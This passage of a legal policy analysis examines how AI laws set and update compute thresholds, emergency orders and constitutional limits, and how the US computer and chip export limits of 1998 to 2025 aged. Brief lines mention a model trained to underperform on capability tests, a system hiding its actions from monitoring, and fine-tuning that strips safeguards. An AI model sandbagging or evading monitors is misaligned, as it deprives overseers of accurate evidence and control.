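Paragraph (a) defines which humans the system is compared with, but how strict the law is also depends on the list of fields. A list of coding, mathematics, translation and legal research might ban models already on sale. If the list also included nursing, plumbing and running a factory, a highly capable system could stay below the limit for years. Drafters could also replace the median with the best specialist, but this would allow much more powerful systems, and testers would struggle to recruit the best specialists for comparison.

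Without paragraph (d), a low score would be a safe harbour. Developers would know whether they complied before they spent more money, but they could also train a model to do badly on the named tests while keeping its abilities elsewhere. Paragraph (d) lets the regulator act on other evidence, such as logs of the model's real work, but gives developers less of the certainty that the tests were meant to provide. As a compromise, the statute could protect a developer that passed the tests honestly until the regulator gave notice of new evidence. Someone must also have the power to replace a test whose answers have leaked or which every new model passes.

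The burden of proof decides who wins when the evidence is poor. If the regulator has to prove what a system can do, a developer gains by withholding the weights and the logs. Paragraph (b) removes that advantage by treating an untested system as forbidden. It should apply only above a compute trigger, to spare universities and other small developers. Paragraph (c) puts the burden on the developer but largely answers Ball's objection about proving a negative, because the developer would have to show specific faults in the tests, such as leaked questions or a field in which the model fails at ordinary work. Such a presumption suits an order to stop training better than a prosecution, which also has to satisfy the constitutional rule against vague criminal laws.

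The presumption for the power to destroy or disempower humanity would have to rest on precursors, and the drafter must decide how many are enough. Suppose the law named ten, each with a test that wrongly flags a harmless system five per cent of the time. If one positive result were enough and the errors were independent, a harmless system would have a 40 per cent chance of falling under the ban. Requiring two positive results would cut that to about nine per cent, but it would let through a system whose only dangerous ability was designing a pandemic. The law could instead require one positive result, confirmed by a repeat test, for weapons of mass destruction and two for everything else.

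## Giving someone the power to change the limit

Compute limits go out of date and capability tests become less useful over time, so a statute that uses either needs a procedure for changing it. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this procedure may be the most important part of an AI law, because the technology moves too fast for any fixed definition of the most advanced models to stay accurate. The opposing worry is that officials might loosen the limit to please industry, tighten it until it covers ordinary research, or neglect to update it.

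### Six updating clauses

| Instrument | Who starts a change | Criteria | Timing | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Secretary of Energy proposes; Congress must approve | None in the clause | No deadline | 10^26 stays |
| H.R. 10538 (Sanders and Casar) | Secretary of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence | None in The Standard's account | Yearly | 10^25 stays, and so does the pause until the department is ready |
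| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Burden on small firms, national-security capabilities, how developers release models, anything else relevant | Within 90 days, then yearly | $100 million stays, but buys more or less compute as prices change |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and no others | Review at least every two years; 180-day wait after a final rule | 10^26 stays |
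| California SB 53 | Department of Technology recommends; the legislature decides | Technical developments, outside standards, whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered | Yearly from January 2027 | 10^26 stays |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Keep the threshold in line with the state of the art | No deadline; at least three months for objections | 10^25 stays |

Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy would write a rule with a new definition and send it to Congress. The rule would take effect only if both chambers passed a joint resolution approving it and the president signed the resolution or Congress overrode a veto. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as lawmakers reserving the right to decide when and how to change the definition. The bill sets no deadline or fast-track procedure for the vote, so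 opponents in the Senate could filibuster the resolution, and ending a filibuster takes 60 of 100 votes. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a yearly plan that accounts for improvements in algorithmic efficiency, but the plan need not include a new threshold.

California's officials have even less power. The Department of Technology must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards when it recommends changes to SB 53, but a recommendation has no legal effect until the legislature passes a bill.

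In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that changes parts of an EU law under a power granted in that law. The Commission consults experts from the member states before adopting the act. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, then has three months to block it and can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either body objects, and either can revoke it at any time. More than two years after the AI Act entered into force, the threshold is still 10^25.

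The FRONTIER Act would require ordinary federal rulemaking, with public comment. If rulemaking took a year, a change that officials decided on at one of their reviews, held every two years, would take effect about 18 months later. A response to a technical development that came just after a review could take three and a half years, unless the Under Secretary acted early.

The criteria in the FRONTIER Act also conflict with the power it grants. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a threshold, but may only raise the Act's threshold. If officials concluded that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, they would have reason under the criteria to lower the threshold but no authority to do so.

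The AI Kill Switch Act would set a shorter deadline and allow broader changes. The Secretary, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days. That is very little time for a federal rule, since a 60-day comment period would leave 30 days to write the proposal and answer the comments. The Secretary could move the thresholds in either direction or replace them with a different test, but could not change the definition of a "covered incident". A new rule could therefore bring in unreleased models like the one in the Hugging Face breach, but not incidents that happen during structured testing.

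### What happens when nobody acts

A change under S. 2938 normally needs the agreement of the Secretary, the House, the Senate and the president. If each had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing in a given year, and their decisions were independent, a change would go through in only 24 per cent of years, and the number already in the statute would apply in the rest. The real chances are unknown, but whenever several decision-makers all have to agree, what happens if they don't is likely to matter more than the criteria for their decision.

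The right default depends on whether the number triggers reporting or caps training. A reporting trigger that is never updated covers more developers over time, but the regulator can sort the extra reports by importance. An outdated ceiling is a more serious problem because it lets through more capable models, and the regulator may have no power to stop a dangerous run.

The default also determines who has to persuade the government to act. Under H.R. 10538, companies could not resume advanced training until the new department was ready, so they would have a strong reason to push Congress to fund it and the Senate to confirm its leaders. If the bill instead allowed training until the department wrote its rules, they would benefit from delay.

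A restrictive default can still go wrong if a president can manipulate the condition for ending it. Accounts of that condition differ. The Standard reports that the department must be fully staffed and have established its safety rules, while the Los Angeles Times mentions only the rules. The earlier summary by Sanders and Casar required a regulator that was "up and running", with clear rules and processes for reviewing models. A president could prolong the pause under a staffing test by leaving a few posts empty, or end it under a rules test by publishing weak rules. A better test would be whether the department had published final rules on every subject listed in the statute, such as testing before training and security for model weights, because a court could check that.

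Sanders' data-centre bill, S. 4214, has the strictest default because only new legislation could end its moratorium. This would prevent officials from lifting it by mistake or under pressure from industry, but also from correcting it if the definition turned out to cover hospitals' computing centres.

### Officials who loosen, tighten or forget

Officials could loosen a limit because they rely on AI companies for technical information, or because a new president tells them to. They could also tighten it for reasons unrelated to the original law. Ball fears this, and predicts that an AI regulator's remit would grow to include protecting jobs. Both risks are plausible, but the history of other technical limits suggests that neglect may be more common.

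The US Treasury, for example, set the $10,000 threshold for banks' reports on cash transactions by regulation in 1972 and left it there for more than fifty years, although it had the power to raise it. Over that time, inflation cut the threshold's real value by over 80 per cent, so banks had to report many transactions that would have been too small, in real terms, to report in 1972. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, adopted most of its exposure limits for airborne chemicals in 1971 and still uses them, though it acknowledges that many are out of date.

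A statutory deadline makes it harder for an agency to neglect the limit. Federal courts can order an agency to take a specific action required by statute, so someone with standing to sue could enforce the yearly update in the AI Kill Switch Act. Such a person could also force the Under Secretary to carry out a review under the FRONTIER Act, but not to change the threshold, because under the bill the official "may" increase it but does not have to. Even when an update is mandatory, a court can order the agency to decide but usually cannot choose the number, so a reluctant agency could comply by adopting the old one again. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons helps, because a court can strike down a decision that ignores the evidence.

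### Sunsets, formulas and one-way changes

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The testing programme in S. 2938 would end after seven years, but the bill sets no end date for developers' duty to participate or for the ban on releasing a system without participating. Read literally, the bill would then ban new releases above 10^26 operations, because developers would have no programme to participate in. The same problem could arise at the start, because the ban would apply immediately while the Department of Energy had 90 days to set up the programme. A court would probably avoid both results, but the drafter could do so more reliably by listing the sections that expire and delaying the ban until the programme opens.

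A sunset is riskier for a ceiling because either chamber can end the law by refusing to renew it. The 1994 assault weapons ban had a ten-year sunset and lapsed in September 2004 when Congress did not extend it. Supporters of sunsets reply that a prohibition based on early evidence should have to win a second vote. As a compromise, a legislature could require a vote on the ceiling every few years but leave it in force if the vote fails. Similarly, the European Commission's power to change the EU's threshold can expire without affecting the threshold itself.

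A formula can change the limit without a new decision. The AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million test does this, because the amount of compute that $100 million buys depends on cloud prices. If chips' performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate and rental prices followed, the threshold would rise from about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, at two dollars per chip-hour, to about 2.4 × 10^26 in three years. Over the same period, better algorithms would be making each operation more useful. A chip shortage that raised prices would lower the threshold and could bring in models that the law hadn't covered a month earlier.

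The formula also gives officials more discretion than it appears to, because the Secretary would determine the "prevailing market price". Cloud companies charge different prices for the same chip depending on contract length and included services. If the Secretary chose $6 per chip-hour instead of $2, the threshold would fall by two-thirds, to about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A statute that uses prices should name the chip, the type of contract and the date.

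The simplest formula is a schedule. A statute could set a ceiling of 10^25 and halve it every year until it reached 10^24. Developers would know the limit for every future run, and no official could change it. The schedule would keep the abilities of the best lawful model roughly level if training became twice as efficient each year. If training became ten times as efficient each year, that model would gain the equivalent of a fivefold increase in compute annually. Tying the ceiling to a published index of efficiency would correct this in principle, but estimates of the yearly improvement differ so widely that whoever compiled the index would effectively set the limit.

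Some statutes let officials change a number in only one direction. The upward-only power in the FRONTIER Act assures smaller developers that the Under Secretary cannot extend the law to them. A ceiling could use the opposite rule, so that officials could lower it but industry could not persuade them to raise it. The drawback is that if officials lowered the ceiling too far, they would have to wait for Congress to correct the mistake.

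### Emergency orders

Rulemaking is too slow to deal with a model that has just been found to be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced in July 2026, would let officials issue orders to individual companies.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would first get a chance to fix the problem and respond, unless the danger was too urgent.

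A provisional order would last no more than 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and rule. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have only five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. After that, the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order unless the facts had materially changed. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

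Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after an incident, but the incident could be much smaller. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct would be enough. So would a system hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, even if nobody was hurt. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The order would have no end date, so the company would have to persuade the Secretary or a court to lift it.

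An order under the FRONTIER Act therefore lapses if officials do nothing, while one under the AI Kill Switch Act continues. Automatic expiry makes more sense for orders that rest on a prediction, because officials should have to keep checking the prediction. Automatic continuation is easier to defend after an actual loss of control, but it would be fairer with a deadline for reviewing the evidence.

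Neither power fully replaces a ceiling. The commentary *congress moves at tech pace* notes that the government would learn about many incidents under the FRONTIER Act but could act only on large ones. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve no harm. Before a training run starts, there may be no incident and no model to test, so it would be hard to show that the risk is imminent. The orders cover only frontier models and models derived from them, so raising the 10^26 threshold would also narrow the emergency power.

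The AI Kill Switch Act does not list stopping training among the actions the Secretary could order. It allows any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and the listed actions are only examples, so the government could argue that the Act also covers a halt to training. A developer would reply that Congress would have mentioned such a large power if it had meant to grant it.

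The bills may also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to it, so if Congress passed both bills as written, a company could challenge a shutdown order on this ground. The sponsors could prevent this by adding one sentence, and the drafter of a training ceiling should include a similar one.

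### What the US Constitution allows

Congress cannot give an agency the power to change a limit and then let one chamber veto the change. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let either chamber overturn the attorney general's decision to allow a person facing deportation to stay in the country. The Court reasoned that an action by Congress that changes people's legal rights has to pass both chambers and go to the president. The same rule would prevent Congress from copying the EU's procedure, in which either Parliament or the Council can block a new threshold.

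S. 2938 satisfies *Chadha* because a joint resolution passes through both chambers and goes to the president. Congress could instead let a new number take effect unless a joint resolution rejected it, as the Congressional Review Act already does for most federal rules. But a president will usually veto a resolution against the administration's own rule, so Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. Under *Chadha*, Congress must therefore choose whether to make changes very hard to adopt or hard to stop. A waiting period is a middle course that gives Congress time to legislate without giving one chamber a veto. In 1997, Congress set a 180-day waiting period for changes to a speed limit on exported computers.

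The nondelegation doctrine limits how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over. The Supreme Court requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but it has not struck down a federal law for lacking one since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), opponents of a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services argued that Congress should have set a numerical cap on what the Federal Communications Commission could collect. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that Congress had given enough guidance by making clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power.

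That decision makes it hard to argue that the Constitution requires an exact compute number in the statute. But the Court also repeated that Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the whole economy than when it concerns a narrow technical matter. The FRONTIER Act would probably meet that standard easily, since it states an aim and allows changes in only one direction. The AI Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable to challenge, because its list of factors ends with anything else the Secretary considers relevant. A power to adjust a training ceiling every year with no stated aim would be more vulnerable still, particularly in a bill that carries up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times.

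Criminal penalties for exceeding a limit do not prevent Congress from letting an official change it. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs, even though people could go to prison for making them. The Court left open whether Congress must give more specific guidance when violations are crimes, but found this law specific enough either way. The attorney general had to find an imminent hazard to public safety and consider factors listed in the law, and the ban expired after a limited time. A drafter could copy those features for a ceiling that officials can lower quickly.

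Even a constitutional delegation may not cover what an agency wants to do. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of vast economic and political significance. Stopping the largest AI training runs in the country would almost certainly qualify. An agency could not safely rely on a general power to "promote AI safety" to impose a ceiling, and the government would face the same objection if it used the AI Kill Switch Act to halt training. The statute should expressly authorise officials to forbid training, and to lower the ceiling even if that stops projects already under way.

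*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects smaller disputes over wording. For forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. If the Department of Energy decided that "trained using" in S. 2938 included inference compute, a judge could consider its reasons but would not have to accept them. But the Court said Congress may still expressly give an agency the power to define a term. The instruction to "update by rule" the definitions in the AI Kill Switch Act probably gives that power, though the agency would still have to stay within the law's limits and explain its choice.

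These decisions give drafters a reason to put the important choices in the statute, though not necessarily every technical detail. If a law lets officials set "appropriate" limits and gives no further guidance, almost every number they choose is open to challenge. But detail can also narrow a law by accident. If a statute lists three reasons for lowering the ceiling, a court may conclude that officials cannot use a fourth, even a sensible one.

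### A schedule with room to move

A ceiling could combine an automatic schedule with a limited delegation:

> (a) No person may train an AI model using more than 10^25 operations. This ceiling falls by half on each anniversary of enactment, but never below 10^24.
>
> (b) The Secretary may by rule lower the ceiling faster, but not below 10^24, to prevent the training of models more capable than those that developers could train with 10^25 operations on the date of enactment.
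>
> (c) The Secretary may propose a higher ceiling, which takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution.
>
> (d) The Secretary shall publish a review of the ceiling each year. A late review does not delay a reduction under paragraph (a).

Paragraph (a) sets a default ceiling that reaches 10^24 in the fourth year if the Secretary never acts. Paragraph (b) gives the Secretary an aim and a lower bound, which should help the statute survive a nondelegation challenge. It also expressly authorises a decision that a court might otherwise reject under the major questions doctrine. The lower bound also protects universities and smaller firms from a regulator who wants to keep lowering the ceiling. Paragraph (c) makes the ceiling harder to raise than to lower, which *Chadha* permits because the joint resolution goes to the president.

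The clause favors strictness, because only Congress can loosen a ceiling that turns out to be too strict. A legislature that worries more about blocking useful research could let the Secretary postpone one reduction for up to a year, with published reasons. The range is also narrow. If training became ten times as efficient each year, the Secretary would reach the end of the range within about a year.

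## How a computing-speed limit in American export law aged

Congress has written a computing number into law before. Section 1211 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 set a level of 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), or two billion operations a second, for computer exports to countries such as China and Russia. Like FLOP/s, MTOPS measures speed, not total operations. The president could change the level, as officials could under several of the AI bills now in Congress, but only after justifying the change to Congress and waiting 180 days.

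### Why Congress acted

In January 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed its controls on fast computers. American companies could sell machines of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence to civilian buyers in "tier 3", a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The seller decided whether the buyer was civilian. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the administration had relied on a Stanford University study that gave too little evidence that such computers were impossible to control.

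Some of the machines soon reached places they should not have. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) recount in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that Russia reportedly installed 16 IBM computers at Sarov, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. A Sun Microsystems computer reached a Chinese military research institute through a distributor in Hong Kong.

The Wisconsin Project, a group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, proposed requiring a licence for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sold to a tier 3 country. The House agreed and the Senate refused, both by large margins, so the two chambers settled on advance notice. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* quotes William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who predicted that the "absurdity" of the provision would soon become obvious because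 computers were improving so quickly.

### Notice, objections and checks

An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above the speed threshold to a tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If Commerce or any of those four agencies objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence; otherwise the sale could go ahead.

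GAO's *Export Controls* (September 1999) covers the first 13 months of the procedure. Exporters gave notice of 938 proposed sales. Commerce sent back nine notices as incomplete, and the agencies let 828 sales proceed and objected to 101, which then needed a licence. Commerce approved 16 of those, denied six and returned 79 applications without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Some exporters responded by selling the customer a computer just under 2,000 MTOPS.

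The procedure identified buyers that exporters had missed. Nine objections concerned customers that had previously received fast computers without a licence. Involving several agencies also seems to have mattered. The arms control agency objected 59 times, the Defense Department 55 times and Commerce only three times, although Commerce said that agencies often stayed silent once another had objected.

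The workload was much heavier than Congress had been told to expect. In April 1997, Reinsch had testified that American companies were exporting about two such computers a week, but the 938 notices averaged 16 a week.

Section 1213 of the same act required Commerce to check, after arrival, every exported computer above the level. When it reported to Congress, Commerce had checked 104 (27 per cent) of the 390 machines exported in the first year. It had checked about half of those outside China but only one of the 191 in China. The Chinese government did not allow visits to machines shipped before a June 1998 agreement, and most later shipments lacked a certificate that the agreement required.

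A GAO official testified to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that inspectors checking an exported computer could confirm its location but not how it was used, which the owner could easily conceal (*Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers*, 2000). By January 2002, the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 checks in China.

### From 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

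Before 1997, the president could change the level by regulation and put it into effect at once. The Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* describes the new 180-day wait as a congressional review period. Congress could use the time to study the president's reasons and, if it disagreed, pass a law to stop the change. The administration had asked for 30 to 60 days.

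The president's report had to cover how far other countries could supply computers between the old level and the new one, every significant military use of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. The president sent Congress five new levels in two and a half years.

| Announced | Level for notice, in MTOPS | In effect | Machines of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
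| November 1997 | 2,000 | February 1998 | Some single desktop chips exceeded this by October 1999 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | Early 2000 | Server with four Pentium chips, expected by mid-2000: 6,250 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | August 2000 | Server with eight Pentium chips, expected by mid-2000: 12,251 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | February 2001 | Linked ordinary computers: up to about 70,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Early 2001 | One Itanium chip, a new Intel design for servers: about 6,500 |
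| January 2002 | 190,000 | March 2002 | Server with 32 Itanium chips: about 190,000; new desktop computers in 2004: 6,000 to 12,000 |

In the first change, in July 1999, the administration raised the licensing threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS. This took effect immediately because the threshold was set by regulation, but the notification threshold was set by statute and stayed at 2,000 MTOPS for another six months. During that time, desktop chips from AMD and Motorola ran at 2,130 and 2,469 MTOPS, so exporters had to notify the government before selling some ordinary office computers to China or Israel.

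At first, Commerce had to check every machine above 2,000 MTOPS even if the president raised the level that required notice. Congress fixed this in October 1999 by tying the two levels together, and a year later it cut the 180-day wait to 60 days.

Neither repair dealt with linked computers. The law covered each machine separately, so a buyer could import many slow computers and connect them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built systems of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while the licence level for a single machine was 28,000. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure because it did not account for linked machines or new chip designs.

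The measure was harder to change than the number because Section 1211 let the president set a new level of "composite theoretical performance", the quantity that MTOPS measures, but not choose a different quantity. In January 2001, Clinton recommended that Congress repeal the requirement. A House amendment to do so failed in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

The fixed unit also caused a problem abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 33 member countries at the time, coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In comments printed in GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the Commerce Department said that the United States had refused to support a European Union proposal to drop the MTOPS limit on computers, partly because American law required that limit. American officials instead asked the other members to raise the level to 190,000. They raised their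 own country's level without such difficulty while the group's level was still 28,000.

The Wassenaar countries finally adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance, in December 2005, and the Commerce Department followed in 2006. The measure counts additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. That suited scientific computing, but AI training mostly uses shorter numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with 989 trillion 16-bit ones, so the measure would leave out most of its capacity for AI. The text of section 1211 in Title 50 of the U.S. Code still gives 2,000 MTOPS.

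### What the president's reports left out

GAO found all five of the president's reports inadequate. A second GAO report titled *Export Controls* (November 1999) examined the first of the five. The president's report discussed foreign supply and military uses but not how those uses affected national security. Instead, it discussed how much the country's security depended on a strong computer industry.

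The president's report also justified the higher level by calling computers below it "widely available" and therefore "uncontrollable", without defining either term. The Defense Department said manufacturers would produce four- and eight-processor systems in the millions, but an industry study the government had used predicted sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor systems and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor ones. Buyers also had to return to the manufacturer to add processors to an eight-processor machine, which gave the government a way to monitor upgrades.

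GAO repeated its criticism of the two reports sent to Congress in 2000, and its *Export Controls* (2001) found that the increase to 85,000 MTOPS was not adequately justified either. The clearest error was in the last report, which supported a level of 190,000 MTOPS by naming ten companies that would sell servers with 32 Itanium chips by early 2002. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was making one.

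Exporters also had no urgent need for the higher limit. In 2001, Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one. Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen 190,000 MTOPS based on the market and what they believed they could control, not on what a military could do with such machines. Computers at or below that level met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own needs.

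### Overtaken, or loosened too easily?

One reading of this history is that commercial computers outpaced the limit. A single desktop chip exceeded it within two years of enactment, and linking computers together made even the higher levels easy to avoid. The government spent its time on notices for ordinary machines, while Congress kept a unit that specialists had rejected. The State Department argued much the same in reply to GAO, saying linked computers could do nearly everything controlled ones could.

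But the market explains only part of the increase. The level rose 95-fold in a little over four years, while desktop computers became only about three to six times as fast between late 1999 and 2004. Officials raised the level this quickly by tying it to larger machines, first a server with four processors, then one with eight and finally one with 32. By 2004 the level was 16 to 32 times the speed of a new desktop computer. Linked computers were a better reason for such a large increase, but the Defense Department's own October 2001 analysis found that they did not match the performance of a single large machine.

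The waiting period can also be read as forcing the executive branch to explain its decisions. Without the required reports, GAO could not have compared the forecasts with actual products, and Congress might never have learned that officials were relying on the industry's predictions. The reports helped Congress understand the decisions but did not change them. All five levels took effect, including the first, which GAO had publicly criticized before it applied.

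The six-month wait may have encouraged the forecasting that GAO criticised, because it gave officials a reason to base a new level on the computers they expected by the time it took effect. But they still relied on forecasts after Congress cut the wait to 60 days, so the delay was not the only cause.

A drafter who wants a similar report to matter should attach a consequence to omitting a required finding. For example, the statute could provide that a new level has no effect until the official has made every required finding, and let affected people challenge the level in court. The statute should also give the decision to an agency head, because the federal law that lets courts review agency decisions does not cover the president's.

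### Chip limits and chips built to fit them

American export controls now focus on individual AI chips. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that met two criteria. The first was a score of at least 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The second was a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

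Nvidia's A100 chip met both criteria for restriction. Within weeks, the company offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, Commerce dropped the data-exchange criterion and added one for performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rules. It scored about 2,370 for processing and 2.9 for density, just below limits of 2,400 and 3.2. This time the rules had a real effect, because the H20 had only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing speed. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it useful for running finished models. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to export it as well.

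The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a Senate bill from Jim Banks, Elizabeth Warren and four other senators, would put such limits into statute. It would require a licence to export to China, Russia and several other countries any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more, or that had a lower score but high density. It would also cover chips with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, which includes the H20. Congress would receive a copy of each proposed licence at least 30 days before approval. Under section 1211, Congress reviewed changes to the level, not individual sales.

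The bill would forbid licences for the most powerful chips. The main threshold is a score of 21,000, with a separate density threshold of 21. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800 and has a density of about 19, so officials could still license it. But any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 would fall under the ban at a score of only 4,800, so Nvidia could not avoid the ban by designing a new chip that scores 20,900. It also means officials could license the H200 but not a newer chip with less than a third of its speed.

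The bill's weakness is its procedure for changing the numbers. Officials could not revise them until two years after the Commerce Department sent Congress a national AI strategy, for which the bill sets no deadline. Commerce took only a year to respond to the A800. After the two years, a change would require a majority vote of a committee of government departments, consultation with Congress and an updated strategy.

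The bill's definition also covers chips that Commerce classifies under its existing export categories, and any that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". In the meantime, officials could probably use that last phrase against a chip like the A800, but Nvidia could reasonably argue that a chip below every published number is not equivalent to one above them.

### How far the comparison with training compute goes

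A limit on total training compute should not fail in the way that most embarrassed supporters of section 1211. One fast chip was enough to exceed 2,000 MTOPS, but a single chip would have to be about 10,000 times as fast as an H100 to perform 10^25 FLOP in a month. If chip speeds grew by 49 per cent a year, the recent rate of improvement in performance per dollar, chips would take about 23 years to become that fast.

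Linking machines defeated the MTOPS level because the law measured each computer separately, but it would not defeat a training limit that counts every operation, unless the developer hid some of the machines. For a training limit, distillation and inference compute are closer equivalents to linking machines.

A limit on training compute would be easier to inspect in some ways. American officials needed China's permission to visit an exported computer, whereas a domestic regulator could demand a developer's logs and enter its data centres. But inspectors have to rely on records once a training run ends, usually after a few months, while a computer has a serial number and a location and can still be found years later.

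A statute that counts floating-point operations could become as dated as one that counts MTOPS if developers adopt a different kind of arithmetic. Officials authorized to change the limit should therefore also have the power to revise the counting method, but be required to keep the limit equally strict when they convert it to the new method.

The most useful parallel is that the government raised the limit even though older computers remained just as useful to weapons designers after faster ones reached the market. An Energy Department report of April 2001 concluded that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers, yet the control level had just risen to 85,000. The president's first report had acknowledged that computers below the new level had important military uses and said that only their wide availability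 justified releasing them.

A training ceiling would face the same pressure. As chips become cheaper, companies will argue that the government can no longer enforce the ceiling, even if better training methods have by then created a reason to lower it. Section 1211 listed foreign availability first among the subjects of the president's report but did not specify how much weight to give it, so officials could treat it as decisive. A statute based on danger should state whether difficulty of enforcement alone can ever justify raising the ceiling.

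## Existing models, exemptions and criminal penalties

Dozens of models will already be above a training ceiling on the day it takes effect. A statute has to specify what their owners may still do with them, who is exempt, and what penalties violators face. Under the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for example, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system at or above 10^25 operations until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready, and nobody could deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard.

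### Whom the pause would stop

If the number of models above 10^25 FLOP grows at a steady rate from the April 2025 count to the 2028 forecast given earlier, it reaches about 65 in December 2026. Some of these models belong to foreign companies that train outside the reach of American law. In the United States, the pause would mainly stop the next large models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. Grok 4's training used about fifty times the compute limit, so a developer planning a run of that size would have to cut it by 98 per cent.

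Smaller companies could still train just under the limit, but as chips became cheaper, a long pause would affect many more firms.

Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* quotes Casar as saying, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." The pause would leave released systems on sale, but developers could not train them further. If researchers discovered a month into the pause that a certain phrase made a released model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the developer could not use the normal fix, which is to train the model to refuse. A filter outside the model might be lawful, unless a court considered it part of the "system". Tom's Guide reports that the department could order companies to modify dangerous systems or disconnect them from the internet, but the department might not exist early in the pause. The statute should allow safety repairs from the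 first day, with notice to an existing agency and a small compute allowance.

The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. If the pause used the same definition, a developer could keep using its best unreleased model internally, for example to design the models it would train once the pause ended. A drafter who wants to prevent this should restrict internal use as well as release.

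### Customers and open-weight copies

Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the pause would cover it. If a hospital fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of medical notes, the training would take about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the original total, and cost about $34. Read literally, the pause would make this unlawful, although the hospital could keep running the model unchanged. It could also fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter version, because training that model on about 15 trillion tokens took only 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

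The exemption suggested earlier for small changes would solve the hospital's problem, but a little fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. The exemption should therefore exclude training meant to remove safeguards or to add a prohibited ability, however little compute it takes.

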